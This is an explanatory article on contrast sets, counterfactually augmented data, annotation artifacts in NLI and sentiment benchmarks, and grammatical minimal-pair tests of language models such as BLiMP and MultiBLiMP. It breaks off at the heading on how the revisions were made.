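# Contrast sets and counterfactually augmented data: small edits that change the right answer, as tests and as training data

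## Why a high test score can hide a wrong rule

A contrast set is a small group of test examples, each made by editing the same original example just enough to change the correct answer. A model that has learned the task should change its answer too. Counterfactually augmented data (CAD) uses the same kind of edit for training, so the model learns from both the original examples and edited versions with different correct answers. Both techniques come from natural language processing, the field that builds computer systems for handling text. Researchers took them up around 2019 and 2020 because a model can do well on a standard test by using a rule that has little to do with the task.

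### Building a benchmark

A benchmark is a set of examples, each paired with the answer that the dataset treats as correct, called the gold label. The builders split the examples, usually at random, into a training set that a model learns from and a test set that they keep out of training. A model's accuracy is the share of test examples on which it gives the gold label.

Much of the work on small edits uses two tasks. One is sentiment analysis, in which a model reads a text, here a film review, and decides whether it is positive or negative. "I kept looking at my watch" would be negative. *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis* (Maas, Daly and colleagues, 2011) introduced the usual dataset, 50,000 reviews from the film site IMDb. The labels come from the reviewers' own star ratings. According to the file that accompanies the data, *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, a review is negative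 if the rating is 4 or less out of 10 and positive if it is 7 or more, and reviews in between are left out. Half of the reviews are for training and half for testing. No film appears in both halves, which makes the split a little stricter than a random one because a model gains nothing by memorising the names of characters.

The other task is natural language inference (NLI). The model sees two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open ("neutral"). For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch" and leaves open "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."

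These sentences come from the instructions for the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. About 2,500 crowdworkers, people paid to do small online tasks, read captions of photographs they couldn't see. For each caption they wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the picture, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more workers each chose a label, and a label became the gold label if at least three of the five people, including the sentence's writer, agreed on it. The corpus has 570,152 pairs. Of these, 10,000 are for testing, and their captions appear nowhere else in the corpus.

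Because captions are a narrow kind of English, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) repeated the procedure in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* with premises from ten genres, including telephone conversations, travel guides and government reports. Their corpus of 433,000 pairs, MNLI, lets researchers check whether a model that learned inference from captions can do it on other kinds of text. Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) built another dataset, BoolQ, by pairing 16,000 yes/no questions from Google searches with Wikipedia passages that answer them.

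### Answers that leak from the wording

A worker who has to write three sentences for caption after caption soon finds quick ways of doing it. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, looked for traces of these habits. For every word and every label they computed the pointwise mutual information,

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) · p(label) ) ],

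which is zero when the word and the label occur together as often as chance would have it, and positive when they occur together more often. "Nobody", "no" and "sleeping" pointed to contradiction. Negation is an easy way to contradict a caption, and a sleeping person is not doing whatever the caption describes. "Cat" pointed the same way, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs. Entailed hypotheses had general words such as "animal" and "outdoors" in place of "dog" and "beach". Neutral ones often added a purpose, and they were longer: their median length was 9 words, while 60% of the entailed hypotheses had 7 or fewer. Some of the habits may go back to the instructions themselves, whose model answers contain "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose ("to catch a stick").

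Patterns like these are annotation artifacts. They come from the way people wrote the dataset, and they predict the label without being a reason for it. To measure their effect, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone. It never saw a premise, so it could not do inference. It was still right on 67.0% of SNLI's test set, where always guessing the most common label gives 34.3%. On MNLI's two test sets it reached 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for guessing the most common label.

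A shortcut can exist without better models using it, so Gururangan and colleagues tested three full NLI models on two sets of test examples: an easy set that the hypothesis-only classifier had labeled correctly and a hard set that it had labeled incorrectly. The best model scored 86.5% on all of SNLI, 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The gap is only a rough measure of reliance on artifacts, because examples that can't be labeled from word counts may be harder for other reasons too. The model's score on the hard set was still far above chance, so it had learned something from the premises, but its overall score clearly overstated its ability.

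Individual writers also leave patterns in the data. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) pointed out that a few workers often write most of a dataset, and that a random split puts their examples in both the training and test sets. In OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, one worker had written 24% of the examples. When Geva and colleagues tested a model only on questions by workers absent from its training data, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on random splits of the same size. Accuracy held up much better on MNLI, which had 380 workers, and they attributed most of the variation there to some workers writing harder examples.

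Shortcuts also appear in text that crowdworkers didn't write, such as IMDb reviews. In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) found that simple classifiers gave high weight to "romantic" as a sign of a positive review and to "horror" as a sign of a negative one, even though a horror film can be excellent.

Researchers still use SNLI and MNLI. *Lost in Inference* (2024) argues that they are valuable for evaluating large language models, and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) again lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the features that a hypothesis-only model ties to contradiction. Machine-written examples can have the same problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) describes a classifier trained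 only on SNLI's human-written hypotheses, which scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on pairs written by OpenAI's GPT-4.

### Why the test part does not catch the shortcut

A random split draws the training and test sets from the same distribution. Testing on new examples exposes a model that has only memorised its training data, but not one that relies on an artifact, because the artifact appears in both sets. For example, hypotheses containing "sleeping" are mostly contradictions in both sets, so a model that learns this pattern gets a higher test score.

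Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call a decision rule a shortcut if it works on test data from the training distribution but fails on data that differ systematically from it. In their toy example, a network has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners, so either position or shape was enough to classify them correctly. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the positions changed, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the positions of the shapes and nothing about their form.

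Pictures with the old layout are in-distribution data for this network, and pictures with the new layout are out-of-distribution data, which pose the same task but come from a different source. For inference, SNLI can serve as the in-distribution data and MNLI as the out-of-distribution data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018), in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, trained the language model BERT on SNLI and got 90.4% on SNLI's test set but 75.5% on MNLI. Part of that drop reflects MNLI's harder sentences, since BERT reached only 84.0% on MNLI even when trained on it. The remaining 8.5 points are a better estimate of how much accuracy BERT lost by learning from captions. An older model, ESIM, fell further, from 88.0% to 59.2%, compared with the 76.8% it reached on MNLI when trained on MNLI.

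A model can do worse on new text even when that text is similar to its training data. In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) compared random splits with new samples of similar text, such as headlines from the same newspapers a year later. They tested seven tasks and concluded that random splits make models look better than they are. In one task, the model had to detect whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped. BERT made 80% fewer errors than random guessing under a random split, but 45% fewer on new samples.

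If a model trained on SNLI scores lower on an out-of-distribution test such as MNLI, something it learned did not carry over. The score alone doesn't identify what, because the two datasets differ in topic, sentence length, style and much else. A minimal edit is a small change to one example that alters its gold label and keeps nearly everything else fixed.

### The picture in two dimensions

If every possible input is a point in a space, the task's correct labels divide that space into regions. The decision boundary is usually defined as the surface between these regions. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) instead defines it as the full set of pairs (x, y) of an input and its label, because sentences are discrete and a surface between them is hard to imagine. A trained model also gives every input a label, so it has its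 own decision boundary, which may differ from the task's.

Gardner and colleagues illustrate the difference with points of two classes on a flat sheet. The correct boundary between the classes is complicated, with bends and pockets. If the points cover the sheet evenly, only a model with an equally complicated boundary can score well. Now suppose the dataset has systematic gaps, whole areas where its writers, out of habit, put no examples. A much simpler line then separates the remaining points. A random split gives the test set the same gaps, so the simple line scores well on it too.

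A test set with no gaps would expose any wrong rule, but nobody can build one for a language. Gardner and colleagues propose picking one test example x and adding examples only near it. They define the local decision boundary around x as the set of all pairs (x′, y′) with d(x, x′) < ε, where y′ is the correct label for x′, d is some measure of distance between inputs, and ε is a small number. A contrast set is any sample from this set, normally of points whose label differs from that of x. In the drawing, some of the new points lie across the correct boundary from x but on the same side of the model's simple line. The model gets these points wrong, which shows that its rule is wrong near x.

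Something similar can happen in SNLI. For the premise "A man plays guitar on a bench" and the hypothesis "A man is sleeping", the gold label is contradiction, and a model that predicts contradiction whenever the hypothesis contains "sleeping" gets it right. If the premise becomes "A man naps on a bench", the label changes to entailment, but the model still predicts contradiction because the hypothesis still contains "sleeping". Edits should be small so that they change the correct answer while leaving the artifacts of the original in place.

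Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that the drawing is an analogy. A sentence has no obvious coordinates and can change in countless ways, so they relied on experts to choose the edits and judge what counted as "close". They also point out that a wrong answer near x shows that the model's boundary is wrong there, but right answers show only that the model is correct at the few points tested.

### Fine-tuned models and prompted models

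Most of the early results concern models that are pretrained and then fine-tuned. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) built BERT by training a network on a large amount of unlabelled text (pretraining), then adding a single output layer and continuing training on the labelled examples of one task (fine-tuning). BERT reached 86.7% on MNLI. RoBERTa (2019) has the same basic design with more thorough pretraining. A fine-tuned model may be trained on hundreds of thousands of examples from one dataset, so it can easily learn that dataset's artifacts.

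Large language models usually work from a prompt instead. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-3 an instruction in plain English, either alone (zero-shot) or with some worked examples (few-shot), without adjusting its weights for the task. One of their arguments for this approach was that powerful models trained on narrow data are especially likely to exploit accidental patterns, so the benchmark scores of fine-tuned models may exaggerate their real ability. A prompted model that has never trained on SNLI can't have learned the habits of SNLI's workers from that dataset.

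But many prompted models have trained on such data. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) turned 62 existing datasets, including SNLI and BoolQ, into instructions and trained a model on the mixture, a step known as instruction tuning. Test examples may also appear in the web text used for pretraining. Brown and colleagues checked for this problem and found it on a few benchmarks.

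A prompt can also introduce a shortcut. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) includes a task about whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. In all the worked examples in the prompt, the good bets happened to win and the bad ones to lose. Larger models learned to judge bets by their outcomes, which made them consistently wrong on the test questions, while smaller models more or less guessed. A finding about a fine-tuned BERT therefore may not hold for a prompted model.

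### One edit, two uses

Gardner and colleagues used minimal edits to test models, with experts writing contrast sets for ten benchmarks. A year earlier, Kaushik and colleagues had crowdworkers rewrite film reviews and inference pairs, which they used for both testing and training. Training on such edits does not necessarily repair the faults they expose.

A test is useful if it finds one error, but training has to produce a rule that is right everywhere, including where nobody has written an edit. If examples are points on a flat sheet and the model's rule is a simple line dividing them, a few new points around one example are enough to show that the line is wrong. Training on those points may bend the line around them but leave it unchanged in every other gap in the data.

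Testing a model on the same kind of edits it trained on may not show whether the training fixed its wrong rule. People who write edits have habits, just as people who write hypotheses do, and a model can learn those too. If the training and test edits come from the same group of writers, the test is in-distribution again, and a high score can hide the model's reliance on those habits. For this reason, Gardner and colleagues kept their contrast sets out of training. Edits that help little as training data may still be good tests.

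## Grammatical minimal pairs as tests of language models

Linguists used minimal edits as tests long before anyone applied them to benchmarks. In the study of sounds, a minimal pair is two words that differ in one sound, such as "pat" and "bat". In the study of grammar, it is two sentences with a single difference that makes one of them unacceptable, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". A speaker who rejects only the second sentence must be reacting to the verb ending, because nothing else differs. Researchers apply the same reasoning to language models, which are trained to predict words from the words around them.

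### From verb agreement to BLiMP

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg brought the method to neural networks in 2016 by taking sentences from Wikipedia and switching the verb between singular and plural. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler et al., 2025) reports that the models of that time struggled when the verb was far from its subject or when another noun came between them, as in "The keys to the cabinet are". Marvin and Linzen (2018) generated their sentences from a hand-written grammar, so they could control the distance between subject and verb.

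These early sets covered only a few rules. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, is much broader. It covers 12 grammatical phenomena, divided into 67 types of pair, called paradigms, with 1,000 pairs each. For each paradigm, a linguist wrote a template that fixes the order of the phrases, and a program filled it from a vocabulary of over 3,000 words marked with their grammatical properties. Some of the sentences are odd ("Sam ran around some glaciers"), but the oddity is the same in both halves of a pair.

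To check the labels, about twenty crowdworkers chose the more acceptable sentence in five pairs from every paradigm. The majority agreed with the intended answer on 96.4% of pairs, and individual workers on 88.6%. Warstadt and colleagues kept a paradigm only if the majority agreed with them on at least four of its five pairs, so they dropped two.

The table gives their first results for seven of the phenomena. The 5-gram model predicts each word from the four before it, and GPT-2 is a neural network that OpenAI released earlier that year. The last column shows the accuracy of individual people. Guessing would score 50%.

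| Phenomenon | Example (acceptable / unacceptable) | 5-gram | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner–noun agreement | Rachelle had bought that chair / chairs | 70.0 | 93.3 | 92.2 |
| Subject–verb agreement | These casseroles disgust / disgusts Kayla | 60.3 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Binding (what a pronoun may refer to) | Carlos said that Lori helped him / himself | 64.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 |
| Argument structure (which verbs take an object) | Rose wasn't disturbing / boasting Mark | 71.9 | 78.3 | 90.0 |
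| Negative polarity items (words like "ever" that need a negation or similar) | The truck has clearly / ever tipped over | 45.5 | 78.9 | 88.1 |
| Quantifiers | No boy knew fewer than / at most six guys | 53.5 | 71.3 | 86.6 |
| Islands (phrases that a question word can't leave) | Which bikes is John fixing? / Which is John fixing bikes? | 57.2 | 70.6 | 84.9 |

GPT-2 was about as good as people at agreement but well behind them on islands and quantifiers. Its agreement score was 22 points lower when a noun of the opposite number came between the subject and verb, as in "The sisters who met Cheryl bake."

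### Comparing two probabilities

A language model of this kind reads from left to right and gives every possible next word a probability. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. Products of many small numbers are awkward, so researchers add logarithms:

log P(sentence) = Σ log P(wordₙ | word₁ … wordₙ₋₁).

The model passes a pair if the grammatical sentence gets the higher total. Here is one pair with invented but realistic numbers (natural logarithms):

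| | The | cats | annoy / annoys | Tim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cats annoy Tim | −3.00 | −6.91 | −7.82 | −7.60 | −25.33 |
| The cats annoys Tim | −3.00 | −6.91 | −10.82 | −7.42 | −28.15 |

The first two words are identical and cancel out. The second sentence scores 3 points lower on the verb but slightly higher on "Tim", leaving a difference of 2.82. The model therefore gives the grammatical sentence about 17 times the probability of the other and passes the test.

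When a test compares the probabilities of whole sentences, the last word affects the result even though it has nothing to do with agreement. Linzen and colleagues avoided this by comparing only the probabilities of the two verbs after "The cats". Warstadt and colleagues tried both methods and found similar results overall, though results for individual paradigms sometimes differed.

Testing a language model on minimal pairs requires no training on the task, because the model already assigns probabilities to sentences. Before BLiMP, the standard test of acceptability was CoLA, a collection of single sentences labeled acceptable or not. A model needed a classifier trained on thousands of those labels before it could be tested. Nobody could then tell how much the model had learned beforehand and how much it had learned from the training examples, including their annotation artifacts.

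### Length, frequency and meaning

Each added word multiplies a sentence's probability by a number below one, so longer sentences score lower whether or not they are grammatical. Rare words also lower the score. BLiMP's pairs are matched in length and differ in at most one vocabulary item, which removes most of both effects. Another remedy is to correct the score. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of models, divides the log-probability by the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads. The syntactic log-odds ratio also subtracts each word's log-probability based on its frequency alone.

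Even in sentences of equal length, a model may favour one because of what it says. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, work out when this matters. They suppose that a writer has a message m and puts it into words either correctly (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0). The probability of a sentence s sums over all the ways it could have come about:

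P(s) = Σₘ Σ_g P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m).

If both sentences of a pair express the same message, the probability of that message, P(m), cancels when one sentence's probability is divided by the other's. The ratio then shows how much rarer the error is than the correct form, which is what the test is meant to measure. If the messages differ, the comparison can mislead. For example, GPT-2 gave "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", probably because people write about one moon far more often than about several.

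### Asking the model instead

Since chat models arrived, many researchers have asked them directly whether a sentence is grammatical. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) did so with three versions of GPT-3. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), the models' accuracy was above chance but low, their answers changed when the question was repeated, and they tended to answer "yes".

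Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, had already argued that asking a model to judge sentences tests both whether it distinguishes them and whether it can report the distinction. They compared the probabilities that six models assigned to the sentences in pairs such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". They also asked the models whether each sentence was good English and, in a separate prompt, which of the two was better. Comparing probabilities nearly always gave the highest accuracy. Among the prompts, showing both sentences worked better than showing one. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a prompt can't prove that a model lacks a piece of grammatical knowledge.

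Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, then wrote a minimal partner for each of Dentella's 80 sentences. Scored by the probabilities they gave the sentences, the models were perfect or nearly perfect on every construction except centre embedding, in which one clause sits in the middle of another. People were right only 47.1% of the time on that construction. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues also repeated the direct question exactly as Dentella's human participants had seen it, with two permitted answers. The bias towards "yes" disappeared in three of four models, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than the people.

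Some of the intended answers were doubtful as well. In Dentella's own data, 43% of participants accepted "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the study classed as ungrammatical. A later set of seven sentences from the same debate had no human judgements until *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) collected them. These judgements differed from the intended answers on six of the seven sentences.

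Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared probabilities with prompting on 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Probabilities gave better accuracy for models below 70 billion parameters, while prompting did better from 70 billion up. The two methods often disagreed about which pairs a model got right, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A model's answers to prompts also predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a near-identical model. Prompting is therefore a reasonable way to test how well a large model judges grammar, but a poor way to find out what probabilities it assigns.

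Prompted scores may be meaningless for small models. Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026), in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, showed 19 models 1,444 Ukrainian pairs twice, with the sentences in opposite orders. Ten models chose the same sentence both times on fewer than 5% of pairs, because they nearly always picked the same position. Training to follow instructions distinguished the usable models from the rest. One model had the third-highest prompted accuracy but was consistent on fewer than one pair in five.

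### What a pass shows

Leivada and colleagues object to testing models with pairs. They argue that people can reject an ungrammatical sentence on its own, so a model that needs a second sentence for comparison differs from people in an important way. They add that if probability tracked grammar, some cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues reply that no such cut-off should be expected, since a grammatical sentence with a strange message can easily be less probable than an ungrammatical one with an ordinary message. They pooled the sentences from several sets and measured how often a random grammatical sentence outscored a random ungrammatical one. Even with corrections for length and word frequency, the figure was never above 75%, while the same models passed about 80% of minimal pairs. The lack of a cut-off therefore isn't evidence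 that a model lacks grammar. But the reply doesn't show that probabilities alone are enough to judge whether a single sentence is grammatical, as a person can. GPT-4's success with the direct question is better evidence on that point.

Models may also be able to pass by following simple rules. In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) note that the verb comes right after its subject in four of BLiMP's six subject–verb paradigms, and that the subject is always the first noun in the other two. A model that makes every verb agree with the first noun would pass all six without any notion of a subject. They also trained 5-gram models on speech to and around children, and these beat BabyBERTa, a neural network trained on the same text, on about a third of BLiMP's paradigms.

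The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, uses BLiMP as one of its tests. Entrants train models on at most 100 million words, roughly what an adolescent has heard, partly to find out how much grammar can be learned from that much language. If a model can pass a BLiMP paradigm using word sequences alone, passing it is little evidence that the model has learned the grammar.

Other evidence suggests that models do learn something more general than familiar phrases. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) tests all 67 paradigms with common words and again with very rare ones, as in "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman." Seven base models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Mistral families assigned far lower probability to the sentences with rare words, but their accuracy on pairs fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 points. Accuracy fell least on agreement and most where the answer depends on a fact about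 a particular word, such as whether a verb can take an object.

Warstadt and colleagues advised against drawing conclusions from a single paradigm. The models they tested mostly identified the ungrammatical sentence when a question lacked a gap it needed ("what" with nothing missing later in the sentence), but failed when a gap appeared where it shouldn't. A model that had learned how question words and gaps go together would have done well on both.

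### Pairs in other languages

By 2026 there were sets of minimal pairs for Chinese, Japanese, Russian, Dutch, Turkish, Romanian and many other languages. MultiBLiMP covers the most languages, 101, with 128,321 pairs that all test agreement between a subject and its verb or participle. Jumelet and colleagues built it by taking real sentences from treebanks, which are collections of sentences whose grammar linguists have marked, and replacing the verb with another form from a table of inflections.

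The replacement isn't always wrong. Turkish, for example, allows and even favours a singular verb with a plural subject. Jumelet and colleagues therefore counted how often subjects and verbs agree in each language's treebanks, and discarded a type of pair where agreement was not the rule. Other builders check pairs by hand, as a native speaker did for all of *TatBLiMP* (2026), a Tatar set in which the sentences of a pair differ by one morpheme (a meaningful part of a word).

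Of 42 large models tested on MultiBLiMP, the best two, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, averaged 90.2%. Both scored close to 99% on English, but they scored 81.1% and 78.3%, respectively, on the 60% of languages with the least text on the web. On 14 languages, small models trained on only one language did significantly better than any large model. Further training as a chat assistant lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points.

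How well a model learns a grammatical form probably depends on how often its training text uses that form, as well as on the amount of text in the language. Ukrainian has a form of a name for addressing someone, the vocative, so that "Oleh" becomes "Olezhe". Babarytskyi and colleagues found that their models passed 95.1% of pairs on subject–verb agreement but only 15.3% on the vocative, far below chance. Vocatives are slightly longer, but correcting for length by dividing by the number of tokens raised the score only to 32.3%. One model with extra training on Ukrainian reached 95.0% with the same correction, so the form is learnable, and the other models had presumably seen too little text that uses it.

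*BLiMP-RO* (Popa, Feroiu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of the amount of training data by training small models from scratch on Romanian, as in BabyLM. Each tenfold increase in captions from children's videos raised scores by about 9 points across 50 grammatical phenomena.

### Faulty pairs

Some of BLiMP's minimal pairs have labels that are wrong or at least disputed. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, checked the original crowdworkers' votes on 348 pairs. For 19 of them, half of the judges or fewer had chosen the intended sentence. One such pair, "James is pleasant to flee from" and "James is apt to flee from", split the judges evenly. In a Quebec French set, 18 pairs consisted of the same sentence twice.

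Human checking is slow, so Tang and Qu tested whether three recent language models could do it instead: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna. When asked to choose the better sentence, the models flagged between 9% and 20% of the pairs whose labels people rejected, while a single human judge caught 47%. These shares are rough because BLiMP has so few disputed pairs. The results are clearer for good pairs that models wrongly flag. Tang and Qu had Gemini rate each sentence separately and looked at pairs in English and Quebec French that most people had judged as intended. Ten smaller open models did 18.9 points worse on the pairs that Gemini flagged than on those it accepted. Deleting everything Gemini flagged raised the smaller models' scores by 5.6 points more than deleting pairs at random. A test cleaned in this way loses many of the items that models fail and people pass.

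### Pairs about the world

Minimal pairs can also test knowledge other than grammar. Hu and Levy used pairs such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". Both sentences are grammatical, so the comparison measures the probability of the message, which a grammatical pair is built to cancel out. Winograd schemas, in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to, are an older, related test.

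COMPS (2022) pairs a property with two concepts, only one of which has it, as in "A giraffe has a long neck" and "A pig has a long neck". Word frequency is harder to control for in such pairs, because the words that differ are the ones that carry the meaning. EWoK (2024) controls for it by changing the context and keeping the final sentence fixed. For example, "The cup is on the left" should be more probable after a sentence that places the cup on the left than after one that places it on the right. The frequency of the words in the final sentence can't explain the difference, because they are the same in both cases.

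Which sentence a model rates as more plausible also depends on its training data. *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026) describes small models trained on different kinds of text and tested on pairs that differ only in the verb. They scored high only when the pairs came from the same kind of text as their training data.

### Where models still differ from people

When models are judged by the probabilities they assign to sentences, the pattern of 2019 largely holds. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) reviews BLiMP scores from 25 papers and reports medians above 85% for every kind of agreement, but below 75% for binding, argument structure, negative polarity items, quantifiers, islands and the grammar of verbs such as "seem" and "try". Those medians include many small and old models, but size alone has not closed the gap. In *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence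 of Language Models*, Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) report that Llama 3 70B scores 84.2% overall, but about 50% on one island paradigm and on one binding paradigm, where a reflexive such as "herself" comes before the name it refers to. People had no such trouble, since BLiMP includes only paradigms for which a majority of people chose the expected sentence in at least four of five sample pairs.

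A shortage of examples seems to explain much of this. Renduchintala and Bhatia trained a small GPT-2 on 100 million tokens, with 1% of the text replaced by machine-written documents containing about 3,000 sentences of one type that the model handled poorly. Accuracy rose on eight of the nine paradigms they tried, including a rise from 37.2% to 78.9% on the binding paradigm just mentioned, well above Llama 3 70B. Warstadt and colleagues had extrapolated that their models would need over 10²⁰ tokens of ordinary text to reach human level on the hardest phenomena. However, the added sentences followed the paradigm's template, so part of the gain may come from learning the template.

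Prompted models are much closer to people. In *Explain-then-Process* (2025), adding an explanation of the rule to the prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy on negative polarity items from 73.3% to 98.7%, but helped only modestly on binding and islands. The three 2026 models that Tang and Qu used as checkers chose the same sentence as the human majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of BLiMP pairs. A single person agreed with that majority on 86.9% of pairs, and the majority of a five-person panel did so on 93.4%.

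When asked directly, recent models predict the majority's choice on BLiMP as a whole better than one person does. They differ most from people on the disputed pairs, where they usually pick the sentence that the template marks as correct even though most of the judges did not. They may be applying the textbook rule more strictly than speakers do. They may also have seen the answers, because BLiMP has been public since 2019.

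## 2019: crowdworkers rewrite film reviews and inference pairs

In BLiMP, a template supplies both halves of every minimal pair. Film reviews don't fit a template, so Kaushik and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write the second half. Each worker took a real review and changed it just enough to reverse its verdict. Other workers made similarly small edits to inference pairs from SNLI to change their labels. A text rewritten this way is called a counterfactual revision, and the term "counterfactually augmented data" comes from the title of their paper.

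### What makes a correlation spurious

By 2019 many researchers were using the term "spurious" for patterns like the one between the word "horror" and negative reviews. Kaushik and colleagues argued that the term has no clear meaning in ordinary statistics. If "horror" and "tedious" both occur mostly in negative reviews, both help to predict the label, and no calculation on the dataset can show that "tedious" is a reason for the label and "horror" isn't. Similarly, a beach in the background of a photograph helps a classifier to identify a seagull, but the beach isn't what makes the bird a seagull.

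The 2019 paper borrows its definition of spurious correlation from causal inference, without the mathematics. A feature is spuriously correlated with a label if changing the feature alone would not change the correct label. The two occur together because something else influences both. For example, if small budgets lead to more horror films and also to more bad films, "horror" will predict a negative review. Replacing "horror" with "romantic" in a review that calls the film tedious leaves the review negative, but replacing "tedious" with "gripping" may make it positive. *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2021) later added a formal model.

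Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, works through a small example with restaurant reviews in which pizza tends to get praise and sushi complaints. Praised pizza and criticised sushi each have probability (1 + α)/4, and criticised pizza and praised sushi each have probability (1 − α)/4. It follows that

P(positive | pizza) = (1 + α)/2.

If α is 0.6, 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive. But changing "pizza" to "sushi" in "the pizza was delicious" does not change the sentiment, so the correlation is spurious in the causal sense. "Delicious" also predicts a positive label, but changing it to "disappointing" does change the sentiment. A purely statistical definition counts any single word that predicts the label as spurious, so it includes both words. Eisenstein concludes that telling them apart requires knowing something about the task.

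The causal definition suits genre words better than it suits negation. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, describe a word's effect on a label with two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if another word that fits the context replaced this one.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that putting the word into an example with a different label would produce the label in question.

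A film title such as "Titanic" has about zero probability of being either necessary or sufficient for a review's label. "Not" can be necessary for a label in an inference pair. For example, "The differential will not grow" contradicts a premise in which the differential adds up to a large sum, and removing "not" removes the contradiction. The word isn't sufficient, since plenty of sentences with "not" contradict nothing. By this test "not" isn't a spurious feature, although negation is one of the best-known artifacts in SNLI. A model should use it, and errs only by treating it as sufficient. Exposing that error requires an edit that keeps "not" and changes its context, because editing "not" itself is supposed to change the label.

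Few researchers have adopted the causal definition. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 papers on the subject and found it in 12. Far more papers called a correlation spurious because it fails on new data (44%) or because it seems irrelevant to the task (36%). A correlation can be spurious by one of these definitions but not by another. For example, the height of the tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so one reliably predicts the other without causing it. Eisenstein argues that non-causal correlations are less likely to last, because how often things are mentioned together varies more between sources than the meanings of words do. This is only a tendency, so whether removing a particular cue helps on new data still has to be measured.

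### Deleting the reasons

Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) had already shown a classifier which words matter, in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*. An annotator went through 1,800 film reviews and highlighted the phrases that would persuade someone to see the film or to avoid it, such as "the romance was enchanting". The average was between eight and nine phrases per review. For each phrase, a program made a copy of the review with that phrase deleted.

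They then trained a support vector machine (SVM), here a linear classifier that gives every word a weight and adds the weights up. For a positive review x and a copy v with one reason missing, they added the requirement

w · x − w · v ≥ µ,

where w is the list of weights and µ is a margin. In other words, the classifier has to become less sure of its answer when a reason disappears. With 1,600 training reviews, this raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. Highlighting only half of the reviews already gave 91.7%.

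A positive review with one compliment removed is usually still positive, so the shortened copy doesn't get a new label, and a classifier can learn from it only through a special constraint like this one. Kaushik and colleagues thought it unclear how to apply such highlights to neural networks, whose features don't correspond to separate words. Any classifier can train on a counterfactual revision, because it is an ordinary text with a label.

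The highlighted reviews are still useful as a record of what people consider evidence. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten language models to edit reviews so that the models' own verdicts would change, and measured what share of the edits fell on phrases people had marked. The share was generally higher for larger models.

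### How the revisions were made

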